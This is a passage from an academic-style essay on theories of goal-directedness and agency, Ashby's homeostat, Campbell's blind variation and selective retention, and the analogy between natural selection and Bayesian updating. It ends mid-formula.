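Self-maintenance is a better basis for attributing a goal to a system. On this view, a goal belongs to a system if the system's continued existence depends on how well it achieves that goal. A bacterium that fails to find food eventually dies, so finding food is its own goal. A thermostat does not meet this condition because it is unharmed when the room gets cold, and neither does a torpedo, which is destroyed when it reaches its target.

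The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela supplied much of the theory behind this view in the early 1970s. They described a living thing as a network of processes that keep producing the network's own components, and called this self-production autopoiesis. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, recounts that they at first insisted that such systems have no purposes, and that purposes belonged to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and in an article with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after his death, argued that life has a purposiveness of its own.

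Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, turned the idea into three conditions. A system S is an agent if and only if:

- S defines its own individuality, so that its own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings;
- S is an active source of its interaction with those surroundings, which they call interactional asymmetry;
- S regulates the interaction in relation to norms, which they call normativity.

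An agent is a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts its interactions with the world in ways that help keep it going. Its norms come from what it needs to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues find that even minimal models of protocells, simple precursors of living cells, can meet the conditions, and they do not restrict agency to living things. A thermostat fails the first condition because a factory made its boundary and its parts. It has a standard for when the room is too cold, but its own existence does not depend on meeting that standard.

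García-Valdecasas objects to self-maintenance accounts in general. He argues that autocatalytic reactions, whose products speed up the reaction that makes them, have the defining features of autopoiesis, although nobody would say they have purposes. The third condition helps answer this, since a reaction that only runs faster when it has more ingredients is not regulating its interactions with anything. His other main objection is that these accounts never identify an individual that benefits. A flame maintains itself, in a way, by burning the candle it depends on, but it is odd to say that this is good or bad for the flame.

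His alternative joins several self-organising processes so that each keeps another from using up what it needs. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas explain how each process can produce the limits that the others require. For instance, a reaction might make molecules that form a shell, and the shell might stop the reaction before it uses up its ingredients. This makes it clearer how a whole can survive because of what its parts do. It is still open to dispute whether this also gives the whole an interest in surviving.

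Some behaviour does not help the individual survive. A honeybee, for example, usually dies after stinging a mammal. If a bee's goals must sustain the bee, stinging is either a mistake or the act of a larger agent such as the colony, and neither description is obviously right.

### How a goal can go unmet

A good account of goals should explain failure, which is difficult if a goal is simply an attractor. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a 2025 preprint, that whatever state a system ended in would then have been its goal, so it could never fail. Taken to the extreme, this would make dying the main goal of every living thing.

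Heylighen can avoid this last result because a dead body is no longer held far from equilibrium. But his definition counts a moth's circling of a lamp as a goal, although it looks much more like a mistake. The moth works hard to stay near the light, returns when a draught pushes it away, and would stop if its energy ran out.

Barandiaran and Rama still treat goals as attractors, but temporary ones. On their account, a goal constrains how an animal combines its habits and skills, and it disappears once it is met. Goals are nested, with maintaining the animal's whole way of behaving at the top and single movements at the bottom. Someone at a party who wants ginger ale tries the refrigerator and, if there is none, the pantry, then a shop, then a café. If they all have none, the person has failed to meet that goal and must find another way to meet the higher goal the drink served, such as feeling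 at ease among the guests.

For a structured series of learned movement patterns to be directed at one of the nested goals, Barandiaran and Rama require the agent to begin it in relation to that goal, to be able to adjust it when something interferes or to change strategy, and to end it in a way that makes sense given the goal. An animal may succeed and turn to something else, or it may fail and either persist or give up.

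The requirement about stopping helps with the cat at the empty mousehole. The cat may prick up its ears at a scratching sound, move to the stove if the sound comes from behind it, and eventually walk away. Barandiaran and Rama give a similar example, a migratory bird that flies to a breeding ground where it can no longer breed. The place still organises the flight, although the goal has become unattainable. A thermostat set to a temperature that the heater can't reach also has an unattainable goal, but it never switches the heater off.

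In Barandiaran and Rama's account, the top-level goal is the survival of a web of habits as well as the body, so a person can have goals that do nothing for their health. This also makes the account hard to test, because observers may disagree about which habits belong to the web. Barandiaran and Rama give no exact mathematical description of goals and say that this was not their aim.

### Adapting to changed effects

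*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact definition of an agent, intended to help researchers identify agents by experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule linking what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects. Survival plays no part in the definition. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

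Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of the cheese, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gives 30%. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left becomes the better option, even though the cheese hasn't moved. A mouse that learns this and switches has adapted to the effects of its own actions.

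To state the definition formally, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable V with a mechanism variable Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its direct causes. For the mouse's choice D, the mechanism D̃ is the mouse's policy. D is a decision, and the system that makes it is an agent, if there is some variable U such that:

- changing Ũ changes D̃, even when U has no further effects;
- changing Ũ no longer changes D̃ when D has no effects.

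The system pursues U for its own sake, and it adapts only because its choice makes a difference. For the mouse, U is getting the cheese. The mouse's position on the squares is not U, because if getting the cheese no longer depended on position, the mouse would have no reason to care where it slipped.

The second requirement rules out as an agent the heater that raised its multiplier from 4 to 9 after a week of chilly rooms. The heater changes its policy in response to results, but not because its actions affect the room. If someone disconnected its output from the room, it would still raise the multiplier in a cold week and leave it alone in a mild one.

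Kenton and colleagues discuss an ordinary thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. As the room gets colder, the thermostat increases the output, which cools the room further. They don't consider the thermostat an agent on its own, but they do consider the thermostat and its designers together to be one, because the designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, they consider a training process an agent if it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

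The torpedo also fails to qualify as an agent, unless we count its designers as part of the system. If someone connected its rudder backwards, it would keep turning away from the ship. A helmsman whose rudder was connected backwards would soon learn to turn the wheel the other way. A controller responds when the world changes, and an agent also responds when the effects of its actions change.

The definition is hard to apply. Experimenters have to choose the right variables, intervene on their mechanisms and make sure that the system has a chance to notice the change. The proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents choose the best policy in every situation. Few cats meet this assumption, and a cat that kept scratching at a disconnected door would fail the second requirement on that occasion.

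### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes or no of Kenton and colleagues with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, shows how much it helps:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

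Here π is the system's actual policy, U is a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome, D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system observes before deciding, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system does. The set of policies π′ contains, for each achievable level of success at U, the most random policy that achieves it. MEG is how much better one predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues U, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

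A mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its moves assumes that it seeks cheese with exactly this reliability, and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as hard to attribute to chance.

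MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top. The more randomness they added to a policy, the lower its score fell. The score for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the goal region, even though the policies were still optimal, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

The score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. An investigator could treat the marble's direction of roll as a decision between left and right, its starting side as its observation, and the bottom of the bowl as its goal. The marble always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures the evidence from certain variables, and that a system may score well for a spurious goal. They suggest that interventions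 like those of Kenton and colleagues could help separate spurious goals from true ones.

### Five cases

Most of the authors did not discuss all five systems in the table, so many entries apply their definitions to new cases. In the table, the torpedo has a ship in range and the cat is chasing a mouse.

| Definition | Marble | Thermostat with heater | Torpedo | Bacterium | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
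| Sommerhoff: directive correlation | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nagel: persistence, plasticity and independence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ashby: has essential variables | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heylighen: attractor far from equilibrium | No | Yes | Yes, while it steers | Yes | Yes |
| Powers: passes the test for a controlled variable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babcock and McShea: goal-directed | Minimally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
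| Babcock and McShea: agent | No | A little at most | A little at most | Somewhat | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: agent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barandiaran and Rama: goal-directed behaviour | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: agent | No | Only with its designers | Only with its designers | Probably not alone | Yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: can score highly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

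People disagree about whether the marble has a goal because they use the word "goal" for different purposes. Babcock and McShea count even a rock as a simple case of guidance by a field, and think leaving it out would hide what it shares with an embryo or a beetle. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. A goal predicts the marble's behaviour perfectly, but so does gravity, which also explains what happens when the bowl tips over. Powers and Nagel have the better case for excluding the marble, because nothing about it adjusts to keep it at the bottom.

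Almost everyone agrees that the thermostat and the torpedo involve a goal, but they disagree about whether this is enough for agency. Those who say it isn't give different reasons. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that these devices have nothing of their own at stake, while Kenton and colleagues argue that the devices cannot adapt when their actions have new effects. A thermostat that made and repaired its own parts, and would die if the room got too cold, would answer the first objection but not the second.

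The bacterium *E. coli* shows how much these reasons differ. It swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. Swimming this way helps it maintain itself. But if an experimenter could make swimming up the gradient lead to starvation, a single cell would probably keep swimming up it until it died. Its descendants might evolve a different response. In that case the lineage would have adapted rather than the cell, which raises the question of whether a lineage can be an agent.

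The opposite case is a computer program that learns to find simulated cheese and relearns when someone changes the ice. It can meet Kenton and colleagues' definition while it is learning. It fails Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions because it does nothing to keep itself in existence and would be no worse off if it never found any cheese. Requiring both self-maintenance and adaptation to changed effects would exclude the program and probably the bacterium, leaving only the cat among the five systems in the table.

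## Trial and error in learning and in evolution

If the descendants of the starving *E. coli* evolved a different response to food, we might say that the lineage had learned by trial and error. In the mid-twentieth century, several cyberneticists and psychologists went further and treated learning and evolution as one kind of process. One of them, the British psychiatrist Ashby, built a machine to show how simple the process could be.

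### The homeostat

Ashby's standard example was a kitten and a fire. At first the kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw. Later it sits at a comfortable distance. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby asked what kind of mechanism could improve like this without anyone adjusting it. His answer was the homeostat, which he built in 1947, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*.

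The machine had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its own magnet had swung from the centre. The currents a unit received turned its magnet, and the unit's settings determined how strongly and in which direction. With some settings, the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there after a push. With others, each movement caused a larger one and the magnets swung away, like the temperature of the room with the miswired heater.

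When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch in that unit stepped to a new position, which changed the settings. If the magnet was still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch stepped again. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the settings from a published table of random numbers. Once the magnets returned, the switches stayed where they were.

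In one demonstration, a single unit acted on itself, and the operator reversed its connection. The magnet kept moving away from its central position, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When the operator reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

An ultrastable system such as the homeostat has two feedback loops. In the first, the magnets push each other back towards the centre. The second acts only when a magnet reaches its limit, and it changes the settings that govern the first. A setting is replaced if it drives a magnet to its limit and kept otherwise, so the machine can reach a good setting without working out which one it needs. The heater that raised its multiplier after a cold week could correct in only one direction, which would have made matters worse if an electrician had reversed its wiring. The homeostat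 would have kept changing its settings until it reached one that worked with the new wiring.

Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat had no memory except its present settings, so if it adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start again when the first returned. A child who learns two times three, by contrast, does not forget two times two. Ashby also acknowledged that the machine's success was all or nothing, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day.

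The worst problem was how long the search could take. Suppose a setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the machine needs one setting that works in every environment it faces. Ashby calculated that if finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average, finding one that works in three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that works in twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

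### Keeping partial successes

Ashby's solution was to let parts of the system succeed separately. He considered 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable in any second. One can picture them as 1,000 wheels, each with half its rim marked A and the other half B, where the aim is to stop every wheel at A.

One method is to spin all the wheels together and start again unless every one stops at A. The chance of this is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds on average, a number with 302 digits. Another method is to spin the first wheel until it stops at A, leave it there and go on to the next. Each wheel needs two spins on average, so this takes about 2,000 spins in all. The fastest method is to spin all the wheels together but leave alone any that have stopped at A. About 500 are left after the first round and 250 after the second, and the last one stops at A after about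 11 rounds. Ashby printed shorter times for the second and third methods because of arithmetic errors, but these don't affect his argument.

A spin is equally likely to succeed in every method, and the methods differ only in which results they keep. Ashby pointed out that a visible crystal contains billions of molecules and could never form if they all had to fall into place at once. It forms because each molecule that happens to reach the right position can stay there while the others are still moving.

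A wing presents the same difficulty, since it depends on many genes and the chance that all the necessary mutations would occur together is negligible. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) gives the biologists' usual answer, that the earlier structures were useful for something else. Half a wing, for example, may have helped its owner trap insects. Biologists call such a structure a preadaptation.

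The calculation with the wheels depends on being able to tell when a single wheel has succeeded. A combination lock gives no sign that any digit is right until they all are, so partial successes can't be kept. Many real problems fall between these two cases because their parts interact. Ashby gave the example of a learner driver who can just about keep the car straight, but veers towards the pavement when he tries to change gear.

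Separating the parts completely also causes a problem, because one part can't use what another has learned. Ashby cites an experiment in which Parker fed a sea anemone alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice, always on the same side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side rejected the paper, but those on the other side still accepted it and had to learn separately. Ashby concluded that a brain needs parts that are independent for some purposes and at some times, but can still work together.

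### Lineages that learn

Ashby described his theory as a "natural selection" of behaviour patterns. Just as successful organisms replace unsuccessful ones because the dead do not breed, stable behaviour replaces unstable behaviour because unstable behaviour tends to destroy itself.

The zoologist J. W. S. Pringle drew a parallel between learning and evolution in 1951. He described the brain as a medium in which increasingly complex forms of organisation evolve, as increasingly complex organisms have evolved on Earth. Physiologists can therefore look for patterns of activity that vary and compete inside one brain. But increasing complexity is an unreliable sign of either process. People often learn a skill by dropping unnecessary movements, and tapeworms, which have no gut, descend from animals that had one.

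In a chapter added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener distinguished ontogenetic from phylogenetic learning. In ontogenetic learning, an individual's past changes how it behaves during its own life, as with the rat that learns to turn left at the fork. In phylogenetic learning, a lineage changes because some inherited patterns of behaviour survive and others die out, as would happen among the descendants of the starving bacterium. Wiener regarded both as ways of adjusting to an environment and did not make complexity the test.

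Which kind serves an organism better depends on how fast its surroundings change. If the food were on the left for ten thousand generations, rats might evolve to turn left without any training. If it moved every few years, an inherited turn would be wrong half the time, but a rat that could learn would find the food after a few visits. In the summary to his book's 1960 edition, reproduced in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby made the general point that when disturbances differ between generations but stay constant within each one, the organisms that resist them best are born with a mechanism for learning. Wiener thought that much of what the human lineage had learned was how to produce individuals who learn well.

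### What "blind" means

In a 1960 paper on creative thought, Campbell named the shared process blind variation and selective retention. Trials occur without foreknowledge of which will succeed, a separate process eliminates the failures, and the successes persist. In evolution, according to Stein and Lipton, mutation supplies the variation, the environment selects, and reproduction retains. Campbell thought that perception, learning and science work the same way. He later named this approach evolutionary epistemology, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* notes that he declined the title of founder because others had held similar views for a century.

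"Blind" does not mean that every trial is equally likely. It means that the chance of a trial is uncorrelated with whether it would succeed. For any trial v,

P(v occurs | v would succeed) = P(v occurs).

Suppose an experimenter rolls a die to decide which of six levers will deliver food. A rat presses the leftmost lever half the time and each of the others one time in ten. Its choices are not uniform, but they are blind, because they do not depend on where the food is. The chance that its first press succeeds is 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6, the same as if it had no favourite. The choices of a rat that always works from left to right are completely predictable, but they are also blind. If a third rat can smell which lever has the food behind it and presses that one more often, its choices are not blind.

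The homeostat was like the rat that works from left to right. Anyone with a copy of Ashby's random numbers could predict the next setting, but the order had nothing to do with which settings would work. Similarly, some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, but mutation is still blind as long as a particular mutation is no more likely when it would help the organism.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant to a lethal virus because they are exposed to it or through chance mutations that happen beforehand. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and then exposed them to the virus. If exposure had caused the resistance, the cultures should all have contained similar numbers of resistant cells. Instead, most had few and some had a great many. One would expect this if the mutations had arisen by chance before exposure, since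 an early mutant would have had time to leave many descendants.

Human ideas are harder to classify. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it was, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. This makes blindness a matter of degree. Someone adding up a bill knows that the method will give the right answer, while someone trying a stranger's key in a lock has very little idea whether it will fit. Simonton argues that the less blind a person's thinking is, the less creative it is.

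### Vicarious selectors

A blind trial can be fatal, so an organism does better if it can reject bad trials early. Campbell called a stored criterion that does this a vicarious selector. Strychnine, for example, tastes intensely bitter, and an animal that spits it out rejects it before the poison can take effect. Heylighen and Joslyn (1992), in *Vicarious Selectors*, stress that this lets a system survive its bad trials.

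Pain is another such selector, and Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl born without it. At the age of one she had a broken and dislocated arm and did not complain, even when a doctor set it without an anaesthetic. Three months later she injured her other elbow in the same way. Her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Repeated experience did not teach the girl to avoid the stove, because without pain nothing in her marked the contact as an error.

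A vicarious selector can itself be the result of selection. Campbell described a nested hierarchy of these selectors, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* summarises. For example, a rat that falls ill after eating something new will later refuse anything with that taste. The rat now rejects food by its taste, illness determined which taste it rejects, and natural selection favoured rats that learned from illness in this way. Testing a mouthful takes a second, learning to avoid a taste takes a meal and an afternoon, and the ability to learn this took many generations to evolve. A rat that plans can even reject an action before moving. Dennett later classified creatures by how they test their options.

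These shortcuts are reliable only in conditions like those that produced them. *Evolution Within the Body*, a book chapter on selection inside organisms, emphasises that natural selection adapts organisms to past environments and does not guarantee that they will suit the present one. An animal has no defence against a tasteless, odourless poison, and dogs will lap up antifreeze because it is sweet.

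Campbell's most ambitious claim was that every genuine gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and selective retention. He used "knowledge" to mean any retained fit between a system and its surroundings, a broad definition that some philosophers would not accept. He argued that an animal that seems to skip the blind trials is using a shortcut that earlier blind trials produced, and that the shortcut itself involves some trial and error. A bat in a dark cave, for example, can detect which directions are blocked from the echoes of its calls, without flying into the walls. The calls serve as the trials and are much less harmful to the bat than collisions.

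Support for this claim varies by field. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, report a consensus about inherited adaptations and an almost equally strong one about acquired immunity, in which the body produces many different antibodies and multiplies those that work. They think the case for most kinds of learning is well argued but less widely accepted, and they claim no consensus about creative thought.

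### Comparing the parts

If learning and evolution are the same kind of process, each part of one should have a counterpart in the other. The table compares the homeostat, a rat at a fork in a maze, and the field of tall and short plants.

| Part | Homeostat | Rat | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | A combination of settings | A turn to the left or right | A plant with an inherited difference |
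| Test | Whether the magnets stay within their limits | Whether the turn leads to food | How many offspring the plant leaves |
| Memory | The present positions of the switches | Lasting changes in the brain | The inherited traits of the living plants |
| Learner | The machine | The rat | The population |
| Feedback on error | A switch steps to a new position | The rat becomes less likely to repeat the turn | The trait becomes rarer |

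Trials in learning and in evolution correspond fairly well, although the rat tries one turn at a time and the field holds a hundred plants at once. Selection also acts on all of a plant's traits together. If a tall plant has weak roots and dies early, it doesn't pass on its height, however useful height might have been.

The tests differ more between learning and evolution. The rat's senses and stomach register food, and the relay in the homeostat closes when a current is strong enough. When some plants in a field leave more offspring than others, the population changes directly, without anything registering the numbers or sending a signal.

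The comparison starts to break down with memory. After the rat turns left and finds food, a trace of the turn remains in its brain. A population has no separate store like this. Its memory consists of the survivors, which are the successful trials themselves or copies of them, so it keeps no record of its failures. A rat can remember that the right arm was empty, but after a harmful mutation dies out, the same mutation can arise again, and selection has to remove it again.

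Learning and evolution differ most in how error feeds back. When the rat makes a mistake, the same rat does better next time. When short plants leave fewer offspring, none of those plants grows taller as a result. In the homeostat, an error at least triggers a new trial and success ends the search, but mutation continues whether the population is doing well or badly.

So if the learner is a population, it learns without correcting any of its members. This differs from how a rat learns, even if one equation describes how both the rat's habits and the population's traits change in frequency.

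### Guided guesses

Critics of Campbell's scheme object that people do not guess blindly. Stein and Lipton remark that if scientists' conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that an astronomer usually comes up with hypotheses about asteroids rather than something unrelated to astronomy. A chemist who wants to know why a compound behaves oddly starts with what explained the behaviour of similar compounds, whereas mutations are not directed at an organism's problems.

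One reply is that people overlook most of the variation. Stein and Lipton borrow an illustration from Dennett, in which a con man writes to a list of gamblers, telling half that team A will win and half that it will lose. Each week after that, he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. If he starts with 1,024 people, after five weeks 32 of them have received five correct predictions in a row, and he offers to sell them the sixth. Those 32 think he has foresight because they never saw the other letters. Likewise, a scientist might have rejected many ideas unconsciously, or forgotten them, or made a lucky guess and supplied the reasons afterwards.

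Stein and Lipton accept that this is not enough, since it would be wild, they say, to suppose that Kepler arrived at his laws of planetary motion through a single burst of hidden randomness. They mainly reply that heuristics do guide conjectures, but that earlier trial and error produced most of these heuristics. They compare a heuristic with the half-wing, which was useful for something else before it contributed to flight. The chemist looks for an explanation in similar compounds because this has worked before, and chemists have dropped other methods that did not work.

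Some heuristics may be innate. A baby's expectation that objects persist when out of sight, for instance, may not be learned from experience. Natural selection could have produced it, which would be consistent with Campbell's claim that the knowledge came from selection at some stage. But if all heuristics were innate, human inquiry would involve very little trial and error, and the comparison between science and evolution would be trivial. Stein and Lipton argue that some heuristics are innate, but too few to have this effect.

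### Whether the claim is testable

A defender of Campbell can repeat the reply about heuristics indefinitely. If someone finds a guess that was not blind, the defender can say that earlier blind trials produced whatever guided it. If those trials turn out to have been guided too, the defender can appeal to still earlier ones. It is hard to see what observation could refute the reply.

Bickhard and Campbell defend the claim with an argument that does not depend on observation. When a process regularly fits some requirement, they say, the fit is due to chance, selection or prior guidance. Guidance must itself fit the requirement, so it too came about by chance or selection. Chance is a poor explanation of regular fit, which leaves selection. Heylighen (1991) argues from simplicity in *The Principle of Blind Variation*. Foreknowledge that did not come from earlier trials would need its own explanation,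 such as design by God, so the simpler theory does without it. He says he is postulating that selection can explain every case of guidance.

Both arguments make the claim more plausible without making it testable. Bickhard and Campbell also use "selection" very broadly. They apply it to the gravel on a road, which collects at the edges because passing tyres keep moving any stone in their way. On this usage, the marble that comes to rest at the bottom of its bowl has probably undergone selection too. If selection covers all this, Campbell's claim is hard to deny but not very informative about learning in particular.

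Claims about particular cases are more informative. Luria and Delbrück could have found similar numbers of resistant bacteria in every culture, which would have counted against blind mutation. A historian who thinks trial and error produced the chemist's heuristic can look for rival methods that chemists tried and abandoned, just as a biologist who thinks half-wings trapped insects can look for fossils. If no sign of the discarded alternatives turns up where one would expect it, the explanation becomes doubtful.

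*Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021) treats Campbell's scheme as both a philosophical proposition, that all guidance ultimately comes from selection, and a psychological hypothesis, that people who have new ideas are producing blind variants. The paper argues that the two reinforce each other, but the proposition could be true even if the hypothesis were false. Psychologists can test the hypothesis by giving people an unfamiliar problem and recording every guess before telling them which ones are right. If the guesses cluster around the solution, and move when the experimenters change it, they are not blind. That result would not show where the solvers got their guidance.

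## Natural selection written as a learning rule

### The replicator equation and Bayes' theorem

In the field of tall and short plants, tall plants had a fitness of 3 and the mean was 2, so their share rose from 1/2 to 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. The replicator equation generalises this to any number of types. If xᵢ is the share of type i, wᵢ its fitness and w̄ the mean fitness of the population, then the share in the next generation is

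xᵢ′ = xᵢ wᵢ / w̄.

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ in the light of evidence E:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E).

The prior, P(Hᵢ), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior, P(Hᵢ | E), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | Hᵢ), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors.

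Harper and Shalizi independently pointed out in 2009 that these formulas have the same form. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) sets out the correspondence term by term. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) uses the correspondence to interpret its theorems about what a reasoner eventually believes.

| Replicator equation | Bayes' theorem |
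|---|---|
| Share of a type before selection | Prior |
| Fitness | Likelihood |
| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share of a type after selection | Posterior |

Suppose 90% of a population is type A, with a fitness of 1, and 10% is type B, with a fitness of 1.5. The mean fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05. In the next generation B's share is 0.1 × 1.5 / 1.05 = 0.143.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has an infection. The patient develops a rash, which appears in 60% of people with the infection and 40% of people without it. The probability of infection rises to 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.143. The doctor's likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1.5 and 1 because a probability can't exceed 1, but only their ratio affects the result. Ten independent signs, each as informative as the rash, would raise the probability to 86.5%,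 which is also B's share of the population after ten generations.

The match is incomplete because a type's fitness can depend on how common it is. If predators learn to look for whichever type they see most, for example, each type's fitness might be 2 minus its own share. When B's share is 10%, its fitness is 1.9 and A's is 1.1, so B's share rises to 16%. It keeps rising until the two types are equally common, and then the shares stay constant. The Bayesian equivalent would be evidence that counted against whichever hypothesis was currently the favourite. Ordinary likelihoods don't depend on what anyone believes, so Harper describes Bayesian inference as formally a special case of the replicator equation.

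Harper also shows that selection brings a population steadily closer to a stable mixture of this kind. He measures the distance by Σ x̂ᵢ ln(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ), where x̂ᵢ is the share of type i in the stable mixture. In the example, the distance drops from 0.51 to 0.31 in one generation. Statisticians use the same quantity to measure how far a reasoner's beliefs are from the truth, and Harper treats the stable mixture as the counterpart of the truth. But the equal mixture in the example is only the point at which the shares stop changing, not a fact about predators that the population has discovered.

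### Which way the comparison runs

John Campbell (not the psychologist Donald Campbell) concludes in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) that natural selection is Bayesian inference. He argues that any process involving a Bayesian update is by definition Bayesian inference, and that the standard mathematics of selection describes such a process. He therefore rejects the view that only minds make Bayesian inferences.

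Shalizi had put the comparison the other way round, calling Bayesian updating "an extra simple case of the replicator equation". A process can obey that equation without having the other properties of Bayesian updating. As Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, the equation describes proportional growth of any kind, once the amounts are converted into shares of a total.

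Suppose someone has £900 in a savings account that pays no interest and £100 in one that pays 50% a year. After a year the total is £1,050, and the second account holds 14.3% of it. These are the same numbers as for types A and B, but nobody would say that the accounts had drawn a conclusion. John Campbell's definition seems to include them, and he would need a condition besides the formula to exclude them.

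One possible requirement is that the numbers represent something. The doctor's 10% is how strongly she expects an infection. She may prescribe a drug because of it, and she can turn out to be wrong. B's share, however, is not the strength of anyone's expectation. Types A and B are also both alive in the same field, so they are not rival claims of which only one can be true.

Bayes' theorem can be applied literally to the population. Suppose A and B differ only in survival, with 40% of A and 60% of B living to breed. Someone who picks an animal at random before the test has a 10% chance of picking a B. If the animal survives, the probability that it is a B rises to 14.3%. The two formulas agree because both take a whole divided into parts and keep some fraction of each part. But the person who picked the animal is the one making an inference.

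Engineers have also built populations whose shares do represent probabilities. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) gives the example of particle filters, which estimate a hidden state from a population of replicating guesses. A program that tracks a vehicle might hold a thousand guesses about its position, copy those that fit the latest sensor reading, drop the rest, and shift the copies a little at random. The share of guesses near a crossroads is the program's estimate of the probability that the vehicle is there, because the engineers made each guess's copying rate equal to its likelihood, which is the probability of the sensor reading if that guess were correct. An animal's number of offspring is not tied in this way to the probability of any evidence.

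The identity is still useful because it lets mathematicians apply results about one process to the other. Shalizi's theorems describe where a reasoner's beliefs concentrate when none of the available hypotheses is exactly right. Under the same conditions, they also show that selection in a fluctuating environment will drive a population towards the types with the highest long-run fitness, reducing its diversity along the way.

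### Mutation as an experiment

Suppose that in every generation 1% of A's offspring mutate into B, and 1% of B's mutate into A. Selection raises B to 14.3%, as before. Mutation then changes its share to 0.99 × 0.143 + 0.01 × 0.857 = 0.150.

A single application of Bayes' theorem has no equivalent to this second step. In a population made up entirely of A, for example, 1% of the next generation will be B, whereas a reasoner who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never raise it by Bayes' theorem, whatever the evidence. Iacovacci concludes that the Bayesian reading holds only for pure selection in infinite populations, and so leaves out one of the main causes of evolution.

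Iacovacci proposes that evolution is better understood as causal inference. In a medical trial, researchers compare patients who received a treatment with similar patients who did not. When an organism that reproduces by copying itself has a mutant offspring, the two share an environment and nearly all their genes. Iacovacci treats the parent as the untreated control and the mutation as the treatment, so the causal effect of the mutation is the offspring's fitness minus the parent's. For a mutation from A (fitness 1) to B (fitness 1.5), the effect is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

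This comparison depends on several assumptions, most importantly that one organism's mutation does not alter another's fitness and that mutations occur independently of their effects. The second assumption is close to what Donald Campbell meant by blind variation. It serves the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial, without which a doctor might give the drug only to the healthiest patients and overestimate how well it worked.

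Iacovacci then adds up the effects of all the mutations that each type can undergo. If pⱼₖ is the fraction of type j's offspring that mutate into type k, the total mutation effect for type j is

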